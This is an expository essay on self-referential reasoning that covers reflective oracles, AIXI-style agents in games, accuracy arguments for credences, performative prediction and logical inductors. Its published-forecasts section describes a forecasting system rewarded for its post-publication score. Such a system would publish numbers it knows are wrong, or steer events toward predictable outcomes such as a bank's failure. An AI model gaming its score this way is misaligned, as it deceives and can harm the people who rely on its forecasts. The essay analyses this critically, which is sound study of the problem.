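No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle replies 1 to any given query. We could then write a second program that uses the first to estimate this probability for the query about itself at threshold 1/2, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The second program is deterministic, so the oracle's reply must match its output with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to reveal that reply, so the program outputs the opposite, which is a contradiction. C does not produce this contradiction because a query gives it only one random reply.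 Computing the oracle would give C the probability of that reply, and C could respond to the probability deterministically.

Leike and colleagues also use this kind of argument to prove that reflective oracles do not provide a general way to solve the halting problem. There is no single program that, given any reflective oracle, can decide whether other programs halt.

### A search that never reports its error

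Leike and colleagues' main technical result is that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program numbers all possible queries and builds a table of reply probabilities. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, with each entry rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

To test a table, the program runs each program mentioned in those k queries for k steps, using the table to answer any queries it makes. A run that doesn't finish within k steps, or that makes a query not in the table, counts as producing no output. The results are lower bounds on the output probabilities, and the table passes if these bounds don't conflict with any of its entries. This test takes finite time. The program then adds one more query and one more binary digit of precision. If every way of extending the table fails, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

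The existence proof guarantees that the search can always continue, since rounding off a reflective oracle gives a passing table of any size. There are only finitely many tables of each size, so the program revises its choices at any given stage only finitely often. The table therefore converges to a reflective oracle.

A system that must act has to stop the search and use the table it has. That table has passed a test, but the test doesn't show how close its entries are to their final values. A conflict may take a thousand more steps to appear, and the program may then have to change entries that it made near the start. A program that runs Kripke's rounds never withdraws a verdict, but here almost every reply is provisional. An exception is a reply about a program that halts without consulting the oracle, because we can run that program. I would trust such a table only with decisions that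 can be reversed later.

A further problem arises if several agents run the search separately. If one stops at stage 1,000 and another at stage 2,000, their tables may disagree, even though both searches are converging to the same oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues have a more practical result for closed systems. Suppose a list contains n queries about programs that always halt, and each program consults the oracle at most B times, only on queries from the list. A designer can convert the list into a finite game with n(2B + 1) players. Any *Nash equilibrium* of this game, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, gives a set of reflective replies. With ten queries and at most three consultations per program, the game has 70 players. Finding equilibria can be slow in games of that size, but each program's output probability is a polynomial in the reply probabilities, so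 the designer can calculate how well a proposed set of replies fits.

### Why AIXI cannot believe in another AIXI

None of the environments that AIXI considers contains an AIXI, so if two AIXI agents interact, neither has a hypothesis that describes its world correctly. The usual guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will become accurate requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the prior gives positive probability to what the other agents actually do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players who have a grain of truth about one another, and who know the repeated game they are playing, end up close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a large class of policies for which the grain of truth assumption holds.

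Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent expects the other to cooperate until some round, or until it meets a defection, and then to defect from then on. Whatever probabilities an agent gives to the possible rounds, its own best policy has the same form, so both agents have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set of policies they consider. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore that agent's best response, which may also be missing from the set. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop as the core of the problem. A solution has to be a fixed point, a class of policies that already contains the best policies for agents whose beliefs cover that class.

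### Choosing by query

With a reflective oracle, choosing the best action becomes something that programs in the class can do themselves. Fallenstein and colleagues' method works as follows for the agent with the two banknotes. Let action 1 be taking the five and action 0 taking the ten, with utilities of 0.5 and 1. The designer supplies a program that simulates the world with either action substituted for the agent's own choice. A second program, E, uses these simulations to output 1 with probability

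(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2,

which is 0.25 here. The agent queries the oracle about E with the threshold 1/2 and takes whichever action the reply names. Since 0.25 is below 1/2, the reply is 0 and the agent takes the ten. If the two actions were equally good, E's probability would be exactly 1/2 and the reply could be random, which would do no harm.

The simulated world can contain other agents that choose by the same method. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. If each player were a program that simulated the other before choosing, both would run forever. If their choices were deterministic, they could not both predict each other correctly, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. With a shared reflective oracle, each agent chooses heads with probability 1/2.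 Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. The randomness comes from the oracle's replies, whereas classical game theory assumes that players can randomise.

Leike and colleagues extend the method to agents that act many times and learn as they go. Their agents consider the class of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. No program can list exactly those programs that halt on every input, but the oracle completes the probabilities of those that don't. The Bayesian mixture of all these environments is also in the class, and so are the optimal policies. An agent can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it needs to, and a final query at the threshold 1/2 settles any tie. So the class includes worlds that contain other agents with the same kind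 of prior, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others. The class also contains every computable environment, and with the oracle from Leike and colleagues' search, everything in it is limit-computable.

### When the agents do not know the game

In a repeated game with known rules, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents with such priors eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the agents have to learn the rules as well, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee this.

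In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads and wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's sequence. But its prior gives a very high probability to a world in which any change of habit leads to zero reward forever, so it never changes and never learns that this belief is false. The first agent has a similar prior and never changes its sequence either. Both agents act optimally given their beliefs, and both priors contain a grain of truth.

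*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probabilities it currently assigns, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. This makes it try actions that a purely Bayesian agent would avoid. Wyeth and colleagues show that some limit-computable agents of this kind work in any computable game, in the sense that for any margin ε > 0, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. The agents don't need to know at the start that there are other players.

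The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent takes to become optimal. It also allows outcomes that a designer would hardly call a success, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. An agent whose exploration leads to an irreversible disaster still counts as optimal if it makes the best of what remains. Leike and colleagues point out that Bayes-optimal agents avoid actions that might be disastrous, which is why they can fail to learn. The agents also learn nothing reliable about situations that never arise, so their policies for those situations may be poor.

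### Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy

Planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces planning with self-prediction. It uses a mixture ξ to predict the world and a mixture ζ to predict its own actions. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It doesn't need a description of its own policy in advance, because it learns about the policy from its past actions.

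To argue that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, Catt and colleagues assume that Self-AIXI's actual policy is one of the policies ζ includes. They don't construct a class of policies for which this assumption holds, but Wyeth and colleagues do, in two theorems.

- Suppose that a program without an oracle can compute ξ's predictions to any chosen precision. Then there is a ζ that gives positive weight to every policy computable with the oracle, and a Self-AIXI policy based on ζ and ξ is one of those policies.
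- The same holds if ξ is a mixture of all the environments that can be generated with the oracle.

The second theorem is more useful. No program can list all the environments that meet the first theorem's standard of computability, so ξ in that theorem can't simply be a mixture of them all.

These theorems establish that Self-AIXI can have a self-model that includes the truth about itself, but not that it will act well. Catt and colleagues' argument that it will act well also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy". Roughly, an arbitrary action must not leave the agent much further from optimal than the actions its self-model expects. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural, leave it unproved, and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which favour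 simpler hypotheses and are the standard choice in this field.

Suppose the yoga student would practise every day if she owned a mat, but her self-model predicts that she would leave it in a cupboard. She sees no point in buying one, so she never discovers that the prediction was wrong, and her self-model can still be perfectly accurate about everything she actually does. Meulemans and colleagues do without the condition by having their agents plan explicitly over a horizon that grows with time, but this brings back much of the computation that self-prediction was meant to save.

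### An oracle for the predictor itself

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different device, the *reflective universal inductor*. An agent queries it with a string of bits x, a possible next bit b and a threshold p, rather than with a program, to find out whether b follows x with probability greater than p. The probability comes from a single mixture over all programs that can consult this same device. The string records the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a query may be about what the agent itself will do next. The inductor resembles prediction models trained by machine learning, which also give a probability for whatever comes next.

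The inductor ignores programs that stop producing output, whereas a reflective oracle fills in their missing probabilities arbitrarily, and these become part of the agent's predictions. Ignoring such programs is mostly a conceptual improvement because, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, the arbitrary probabilities don't stop predictions from converging to the truth as long as the real universe always produces another output.

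The inductor also has two drawbacks. Its prior is built in, so all agents that use it must share that prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can each have their own. A program must also set a limit on the number of consultations before it consults the inductor about its next bit of output, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With a reflective oracle, they can plan over an infinite future.

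Agents of this kind can also reach different outcomes. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents hold everyone else's behaviour fixed when they compare their own actions, so they defect in a single prisoner's dilemma even against exact copies of themselves. Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose, which can make cooperation the better option. This difference comes from the rule for valuing actions, since Meulemans and colleagues' agents can use either device.

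### Many oracles, and the need to share one

More than one oracle satisfies the definition of a reflective oracle. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output the oracle's answer. This program is the counterpart of the self-supporting sentence η. Depending on the reflective oracle, it always outputs 1, never outputs 1, or outputs 1 half the time.

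The same freedom affects how agents behave. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Suppose two self-driving cars meet on a narrow road and each can steer to its own left or its own right. With one oracle they both steer left, with another they both steer right, and with a third they each choose at random and crash half the time. All three oracles are reflective, so whoever selects the oracle decides how the cars behave, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the first two oracles to the third.

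If the cars have different oracles, one may steer left and the other right, which guarantees a crash. The general results also fail, because an agent's class of hypotheses covers programs that use its own oracle, and that class may not include the behaviour of an agent with a different oracle.

A dispute about randomising shows how much the theory relies on the shared oracle. Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that rational players cannot in general learn to predict one another. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. If a small random amount is added to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero, so the players stop randomising. At least one of them must then fail to predict the other or fail to act on its prediction. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of policies is countable and that their setting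 doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle determines the completed probabilities of non-halting programs, which influence the agents' beliefs enough to make the two options exactly equal in value. This answers the objection within the theory, but it also means that the equilibrium can depend on a common device that adjusts both players' beliefs in just the right way. That is a strong assumption for two systems built by different companies.

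Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for separate agents, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They consider it sensible for self-prediction, where one agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. This works even if the real environment contains no oracle, because the environment only has to be in the class, which includes every computable environment.

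### What the oracle gives a designer

A reflective oracle does well on the first test, since halving leads to a number for every program, including C and D. But the agent often can't tell whether the number describes what the program does or was supplied only because the program never halts. On the second test, the designer has to choose between an approximation with unknown error and a closed list of programs for which the oracle's replies can be worked out.

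For the third test, we can ask whether an agent could use the oracle to confirm that the oracle is reflective. Let V be a program that runs other programs that never consult the oracle. Whenever one of them halts with a definite output, V checks the oracle's reply about that program. V outputs 1 if it finds a wrong reply, and otherwise keeps looking. If the oracle is reflective, V never halts, so the definition permits any completed probability for V's output, even 1. A reflective oracle may therefore report that V is certain to find a mistake. A designer can build an agent to trust the oracle, but the agent can't get that assurance from the oracle itself.

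The fourth test concerns choice. The agent takes the ten-dollar note, and it never has to divide by the zero probability of taking the five, because it uses a simulation in which its action has been replaced. However, the designer had to supply that simulation and mark where the agent's action goes in it. This amounts to giving the agent a controller, which Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy lacks. Emmy is also smaller than her world, whereas an agent with a reflective oracle can reason for an unlimited time about every environment in its class. Its world can match it only because other things in that world may use the oracle too.

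The fifth test is Alice's promotion. If her boss learns her credence by querying the oracle, his rule is the program C. Alice can search for the probability that he will promote her and find that it is 1/2. This is correct, because the oracle's reply to him is random and he promotes her half the time. A boss who could read the exact number 1/2 from a printout would not depend on a random reply, and would turn her down every time. Such a boss might exist in a real office, but the theory cannot represent him, because no program that uses the oracle can establish that the number is exactly 1/2.

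## Credences that change the fact they are about

The constructions so far give Alice a range, a frequency close to 1/2, or odds that hold only while her boss's answer is partly random. None of them determines which credence she should adopt when he reads it exactly and reacts to it. Philosophers have treated this as a question about rationality, and machine learning researchers face a similar question whenever people can read forecasts about themselves.

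### Accuracy in the world that a credence brings about

One popular defence of coherence appeals to accuracy, a strategy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls epistemic utility theory. We again measure the error of a credence by its squared distance from the truth. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a smaller total error however the facts turn out.

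Suppose Alice has credence 1/2 that she will be promoted and credence 1 that she won't. Credences of 1/4 and 3/4 seem better, because they lower her total error from 1.25 to 1.125 if she is promoted and from 0.25 to 0.125 if she isn't. But her boss's decision depends on her credence that she will be promoted. At 1/2, she isn't promoted, so her total error is 0.25. If she moves to 1/4, her boss promotes her, and her total error rises to 1.125.

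Michael Caie built an argument on this in 2013. Applied to Alice, it runs as follows.

1. The aim in forming credences is accuracy.
2. A rational agent has the credences that would serve this aim best if she adopted them.
3. Alice's credence in her promotion determines whether she gets it. So we should judge each pair of credences only in the world that would result from it.
4. Judged in this way, the best pair is 1/2 in promotion and 1 in its negation.
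5. These add up to 1.5, so rationality requires Alice to be incoherent.

For step 4, let x be Alice's credence that she will be promoted and y her credence that she won't. If x is at least 1/2, she isn't promoted and her error is x² + (1 − y)², which is smallest at x = 1/2 and y = 1, where it is 0.25. If x is below 1/2, she is promoted and her error is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25. If her credences are coherent, y = 1 − x, so her error is 2x² in the first case and 2(1 − x)² in the second. The lowest error she can then have is 0.5, again at x = 1/2.

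### What else the criterion demands

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which rests on the view that credences are rational if the agent can expect them to promote accuracy. Caie calls this view *credal consequentialism* in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*. He lists other surprising consequences of this view, including "epistemic bribes", where an agent gains accuracy overall by believing something absurd.

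Hilary Greaves described the best-known epistemic bribe in 2013. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 1/2, which gives an expected total squared error of 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. She can predict this with certainty, so her total squared error is only 1, from her false belief about the child in front of her.

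Campbell-Moore shows how much else the criterion demands in self-referential cases.

- **Negative credences.** Take a sentence that is true exactly if its own credence lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. The most accurate credence is −1/4, which makes the sentence false and costs only 1/16. The usual accuracy argument explains why credences should lie between 0 and 1, but this version has to assume it.
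- **Failures of introspection.** Suppose Alice's boss also promotes people whose credence is exactly 1/2. Her best credence is then 1/2, which gets her the job. She is therefore only 1/2 sure of something equivalent to "my credence is at most 1/2", although it is true.
- **Different credences in equivalent sentences.** If the reasoner considers π together with "π or 0 = 1", it should give the first 1/2 and the second 0.
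- **Dependence on the measure of error.** Let δ be true if its credence is at most 0.5, or if its credence is at most 0.6 and that of its negation is at least 0.2. The pair (0.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.25, and the pair (0.6, 0.2) has 0.2. By absolute distance the errors are 0.5 and 0.6, so the ranking reverses.

These are instances of a general result. If the language can describe enough sets of credences, every pair of credences close enough to one of the two possible truths is the most accurate pair for some sentence. So we can't rescue the criterion by replacing coherence with slightly looser laws.

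The failure of introspection weakens Caie's position in particular. His second argument for allowing incoherence was that coherence conflicts with introspection, but a reasoner that gives up coherence and follows his accuracy criterion still can't keep introspection.

Caie does not think such consequences clearly refute the view. Consequentialism in ethics has surprising implications too, and he finds it a delicate question whether these are counterexamples or discoveries. His own objection is that the view often fails to distinguish between an agent's options. To work out a credence's expected accuracy, she has to consider how accuracy might depend on adopting it. If there are possibilities she can't entertain and hasn't ruled out, the expectation may be undefined. The view then has to treat all her options as permissible, all as impermissible, or none as open to assessment. An embedded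 reasoner would often be in this position, since it is too small to represent everything that might react to it.

I think the dependence on the accuracy measure is the worst problem for a designer. In the usual accuracy argument, many measures lead to the same requirement, coherence. Here the choice of loss function, which an engineer might make for convenience, would change what the system believes.

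### Fitting the world, or making it fit

Campbell-Moore rejects premise 2, following Konek and Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of *coming to have* a credence from the accuracy of the credence judged from one's present position. Credences are supposed to fit the world, so changing the world to fit them doesn't count in an agent's favor.

A reasoner can still judge credences from its present position in two ways. Suppose it gives π a credence of 1/3 and its negation 2/3. Caie's criterion recommends 1/2 and 1. If the reasoner instead calculates expected error by weighting "π is true" by 1/3 and "π is false" by 2/3, it will conclude that its current credences are best and keep them. But an introspective reasoner knows that its credence in π is below 1/2 and can infer that π is true, so the best credences from its present position are 1 and 0.

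Campbell-Moore prefers the last answer, because the weighted calculation ignores the fact that π is about the reasoner's own credences. Her example is Sophie, who is certain that a coin has landed tails and that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences are coherent, so she has nothing to correct according to the weighted calculation. They would be reasonable if the second were about a stranger's credence in heads instead of her own.

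Her preferred criterion is the one behind the revision rule for possible worlds, so no precise credence in π satisfies it. A designer would want a definite answer, but I think this is the right diagnosis, because Caie's criterion gives one only by rewarding Alice for arranging to be refused.

### Betting against oneself

Betting leads to the same difficulty. Suppose Alice will buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if she gets the promotion, at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is at least 1/2, a bookmaker sells her the ticket for at least 50 cents, and it is worthless because she doesn't get the promotion. If her credence is lower, he buys the ticket from her for less than 50 cents, and she has to pay him a dollar. She loses at least 50 cents whatever her credence is, so no credence satisfies the usual rule that a rational agent's credences never allow a sure loss.

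We could ask her to minimise the loss instead. Campbell-Moore considers several versions of this and settles on the average loss over one-dollar bets on the separate sentences. This is Caie's criterion with absolute distance as the measure of error, so it has the same defects. It can also conflict with the version that uses squared error. In the example with δ, someone who minimises betting losses picks (0.5, 0), which is not the pair that minimises squared error.

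Campbell-Moore proposes instead that in such cases an agent shouldn't bet with her credences. If Alice's credence is 0.3 and she knows it, she also knows that her boss will promote her, so she should pay anything up to a dollar for the ticket. If her credence is 0.7, she should pay nothing. Alice can still use her credences to bet on ordinary coins. For mixed sentences, Campbell-Moore leaves the general rule open, but she suggests that the price of a ticket on "Heads or π" would be the credence in Heads if the credence in π is at least 1/2, and a dollar otherwise.

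A system built this way would store one number as its credence and act on another. This protects it only while the predictor uses the stored number. Campbell-Moore mentions a variant of π that is true if its *fair betting price* is below 1/2, and the original problem returns for prices. A deployed system's actions are usually easier to observe than its credences, so this variant may be more realistic.

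### Believing that one is wrong

Alice could avoid all this by doubting that her boss follows the rule. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish evidence that one's own judgement is unreliable, meaning that its output has little to do with the truth, from evidence that it is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and prove limits on how far someone can reasonably regard herself as mistaken about a subject.

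Alice's credence in her boss's rule has such a limit. Suppose she is coherent and introspective, and her credence in her promotion is x. If x is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is, so she is also certain that the rule holds exactly if she doesn't get the job. Her credence in the rule must then be 1 − x. If x is below 1/2, similar reasoning shows that her credence in the rule must be x. Either way, it can't exceed 1/2, even if she has strong evidence for the rule, such as twenty years of personnel records and a signed confession from her boss.

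Bommarito (2010) argues in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that it can sometimes be rational for agents like us to regard ourselves as anti-experts, and describes cases where doing so makes real people more rational. Software would have its own reasons for doing so. A system could log its credence and the outcome each time it met a predictor that made the outcome depend on that credence, and find that it was on the wrong side of 1/2 every time. Making the system discount the log to stay coherent would be bad engineering.

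If Alice believes her evidence, she has to give up coherence, introspection or the assumption that her credence is a single number. Bowen recommends suspending judgement about the probabilistic liar, and treats suspended judgement as a definite attitude that we should represent by imprecise credences, not as the absence of an opinion. This weakens the coherence requirement in a principled way, whereas Caie's criterion replaces it with whatever happens to score well.

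The boss can react to suspended judgement too. Suppose he promotes anyone who doesn't have a precise credence of 1/2 or more, including people who suspend judgement. If Alice suspends judgement and knows that she does, she can infer that she will get the job, which gives her good reason to become confident. Once she does, he turns her down. Bowen answers such "revenge" problems by arguing that a rational agent can have indeterminate attitudes, so that there is no fact about which attitude the agent has. Perhaps human minds can be like this, but it is harder to see how a program could be, since its memory has definite contents.

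### When the boss reacts by degrees

Alice's problem arises because the boss's decision changes abruptly when her credence reaches 1/2. In Greaves's own version, the chance of promotion is 1 minus Alice's credence, so a credence of 1/2 matches the chance exactly.

Let f(c) be the chance that Alice gets the promotion if her credence is c. A credence is *stable* if f(c) = c, meaning it is still correct after the boss has reacted to it. If f(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, greater confidence lowers her chance without settling the outcome, and the stable credence is 0.6.

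She can find the credence of 0.6 without solving the equation if she faces many similar decisions, or can work out how her boss would respond to each credence. She starts with some credence, finds the resulting chance, adopts that as her new credence and repeats. Starting from 0, she gets 0.9, 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on. The distance from 0.6 halves each time because the slope of the response is −0.5.

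This method fails for a steeper response. Let f(c) = 2 − 2.5c, with values above 1 set to 1 and values below 0 set to 0. There is still a stable credence at 4/7 (about 0.571), but updating from 0 alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Starting close to 4/7 doesn't help, because each step multiplies the error by 2.5 until the credence reaches 0 or 1.

Averaging solves this problem. Alice adopts the average of all the responses so far, instead of the latest one.

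| Credence in round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, latest response | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.563 | 0.619 |
| f(c) = 2 − 2.5c, latest response | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(c) = 2 − 2.5c, average of responses | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.573 | 0.572 |

She has to *adopt* the average in each round. If she kept cycling between 0 and 1 and averaged the responses afterwards, she would get 1/2, but the response to a credence of 1/2 is 0.75. The method also works, more slowly, if she never learns the chances and can only count how often she gets promoted. So a system can use the method without a model of the predictor, as long as the predictor's habits don't change.

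If f is continuous, a stable credence must exist. At c = 0, f(c) can't be below c, and at c = 1 it can't be above c, so the difference f(c) − c, which changes continuously, must be zero somewhere. With the original boss, f drops from 1 to 0 at c = 1/2 without taking any value in between, so f(c) never equals c. Averaging then leads to credences that tend to 1/2, as in relative-frequency revision, but 1/2 is not stable. It would be stable if the boss tossed a fair coin whenever he read exactly 1/2, and a reflective oracle randomises at the threshold for the same reason.

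Imprecise reading has a similar effect. Suppose the boss applies his sharp rule but misreads Alice's credence by a random amount, with every error up to 0.1 in either direction equally likely. Her chance of promotion then falls steadily from 1 at a credence of 0.4 to 0 at 0.6, and a credence of 0.5 is stable. If he misreads by at most 0.001, the stable credence is still 0.5, but her chance is already 0 at 0.501. So a stable credence may exist but be useless to a reasoner that can't control its credences that finely.

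If f is continuous and never increases, there is exactly one stable credence, but if it increases there may be several. Suppose the yoga student's chance of managing the handstand is 2c − 0.5, with the same cut-offs. Then 0, 1/2 and 1 are all stable. If she starts at 0.55, updating takes her to 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, and if she starts at 0.45, it takes her to 0. Averaging doesn't make 1/2 easier to reach, because it corrects overshooting, and here each update moves her further from 1/2 in the same direction.

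### Published forecasts

A forecaster whose audience reacts to the forecast is in Alice's position. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for this in machine learning in 2020. They distinguish two goals for a predictive model that affects the data it will be used on.

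- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would predict better on the data that result from publishing this one.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error on the data that result from publishing *it*.

The distinction between stable and optimal models resembles the dispute between Campbell-Moore and Caie. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, while an optimal model satisfies Caie's criterion. Repeated updating corresponds to retraining a model on the data that its last version produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. For a single probability and squared error, this means that the actual probability, as a function of the predicted one, has a slope between −1 and 1.

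The two goals come apart even in mild cases. If the forecast is c and the event has chance f(c), the expected squared error is

(c − f(c))² + f(c)(1 − f(c)).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the chance, and a stable forecast makes it zero. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and a forecaster can reduce it by moving the chance closer to 0 or 1. When f(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c, the forecaster can lower its expected error slightly by publishing a number it knows to be wrong. The stable forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24, while the most accurate forecast, 0.575, leads to a chance of 0.6125 and has an expected error of 0.23875.

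Caie's criterion gives a worse result here. If Alice may also choose her credence in the negation freely, her expected total error is smallest when her credence is about 0.543 in promotion and about 0.371 in its negation, which add up to 0.914 rather than 1. In the original story her incoherence was excusable, because no coherent credences would have been right. Now credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent, stable and equal to the true chances, but they fail the criterion because their expected error is 0.48 and the incoherent pair's is 0.474. I think this is a stronger objection than the negative credences, because it needs no specially designed sentence.

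With the yoga student's response, the difference is much larger. A forecast of 1/2 is stable and has an expected error of 0.25. A forecast of 0.75 isn't stable, but it makes the handstand certain, so its error is 0.0625. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are stable and have no error.

How a designer trains a forecaster therefore affects how its forecasts influence their audience. If the designer fits each version to the data that the last version produced, and the process converges, it produces a stable forecast. If the designer instead rewards the system for its score after publication, the system has an incentive to find the optimal forecast, and so to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. Suppose depositors respond to forecasts of a bank's failure as the yoga student responds to her own confidence. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would both be perfectly accurate, and a system that optimized only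 its score would have no reason to prefer 0, the forecast that lets the bank survive.

Neither goal takes account of which outcome people want. Alice wants the promotion, and with f(c) = 0.9 − 0.5c her chance is highest, at 0.9, when her credence is 0. That credence is neither stable nor accurate. Similarly, a flood warning succeeds if it gets people to repair the dam, which makes the warning false. Accuracy is therefore the wrong thing to reward in a system meant to issue such warnings.

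Sometimes the designer can break the loop by asking for a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and keeping the answer from the people it concerns. This doesn't work for Alice, because her boss reads her credence directly. An AI system is in the same position if its operators inspect its internal states and act on what they find.

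## Computable reasoners that forecast themselves

When a predictor reacts gradually, Alice can find a stable credence by repeatedly adjusting her opinion, and a program could do the same. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies a related idea to the whole language of arithmetic. The program it describes gives probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them every day. Anyone with enough time can compute its output for a given day, which isn't true of a reflective oracle. But its guarantees concern the long run and include no date by which it will have got anything right.

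The program is designed to handle uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit too. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7.

### A market in sentences

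A *logical inductor* is a market whose prices serve as credences. A share in the sentence φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a credence of 0.7 in φ means the inductor will buy or sell shares in φ for 70 cents. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, each day's price list covers finitely many sentences, and every other sentence has price 0.

A separate program, the *deductive process*, slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A good inductor should give these theorems high prices long before they appear.

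The *traders* are programs too. On day n, a trader produces a formula for how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. It must do this in time that grows at most polynomially with n. The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a jump in the size of an order.

A trader *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Since the deductive process may never settle some sentences, we value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem appears, and then earns 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it spends 5 dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and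 ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", those shares are worth at least 10 dollars, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This weakens the traditional demand that nobody can make a sure profit from a reasoner's credences. Only a reasoner that knew every logical truth could meet the traditional demand, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem the reasoner doesn't can make money by betting on it.

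### Finding each day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On each day n, their program does the following.

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. To make such a list, one can pair every program with every polynomial time limit and ignore the output of programs that overrun.
2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders so as never to lose more than b dollars.
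3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, however the sentences turn out.

The limits in step 4 add up to less than a dollar over all days. The copies' weighted losses can never exceed two dollars in total, so if any single trader made unlimited profits, the combined trader would too. Therefore no trader on the list exploits the market.

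The prices in step 4 must allow for orders that depend on those same prices. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule for adjusting any list of prices for the sentences in the orders. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 1 or 0. The rule is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain.

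A version of π shows why the orders have to be continuous. Let χ be true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price would profit whatever the price was. A trader with continuous orders might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between. It does nothing at 50 cents, so the market can set that price without losing money to it. In effect, continuity limits how precisely traders can respond to prices.

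The program tries one list of rational prices after another until one keeps the gain below the limit, so it doesn't need to find the exact fixed point. It can check each list in finite time because the orders mention only finitely many sentences. The search always ends because some rational prices close to the fixed point pass the check. The search for a reflective oracle may have to keep changing its earlier entries, but this program never changes a past day's prices. It can finish each day's work because the prices only have to keep the traders from profiting, which is much easier than being correct.

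### Sentences about the inductor's own prices

Every sentence about the inductor's current prices refers to a specific day. "The price of φ on day 1,000 is above 70 cents" is about the output of a program, so the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove it. The diagonal lemma still produces self-referential sentences, but each becomes an ordinary mathematical fact after the day it refers to.

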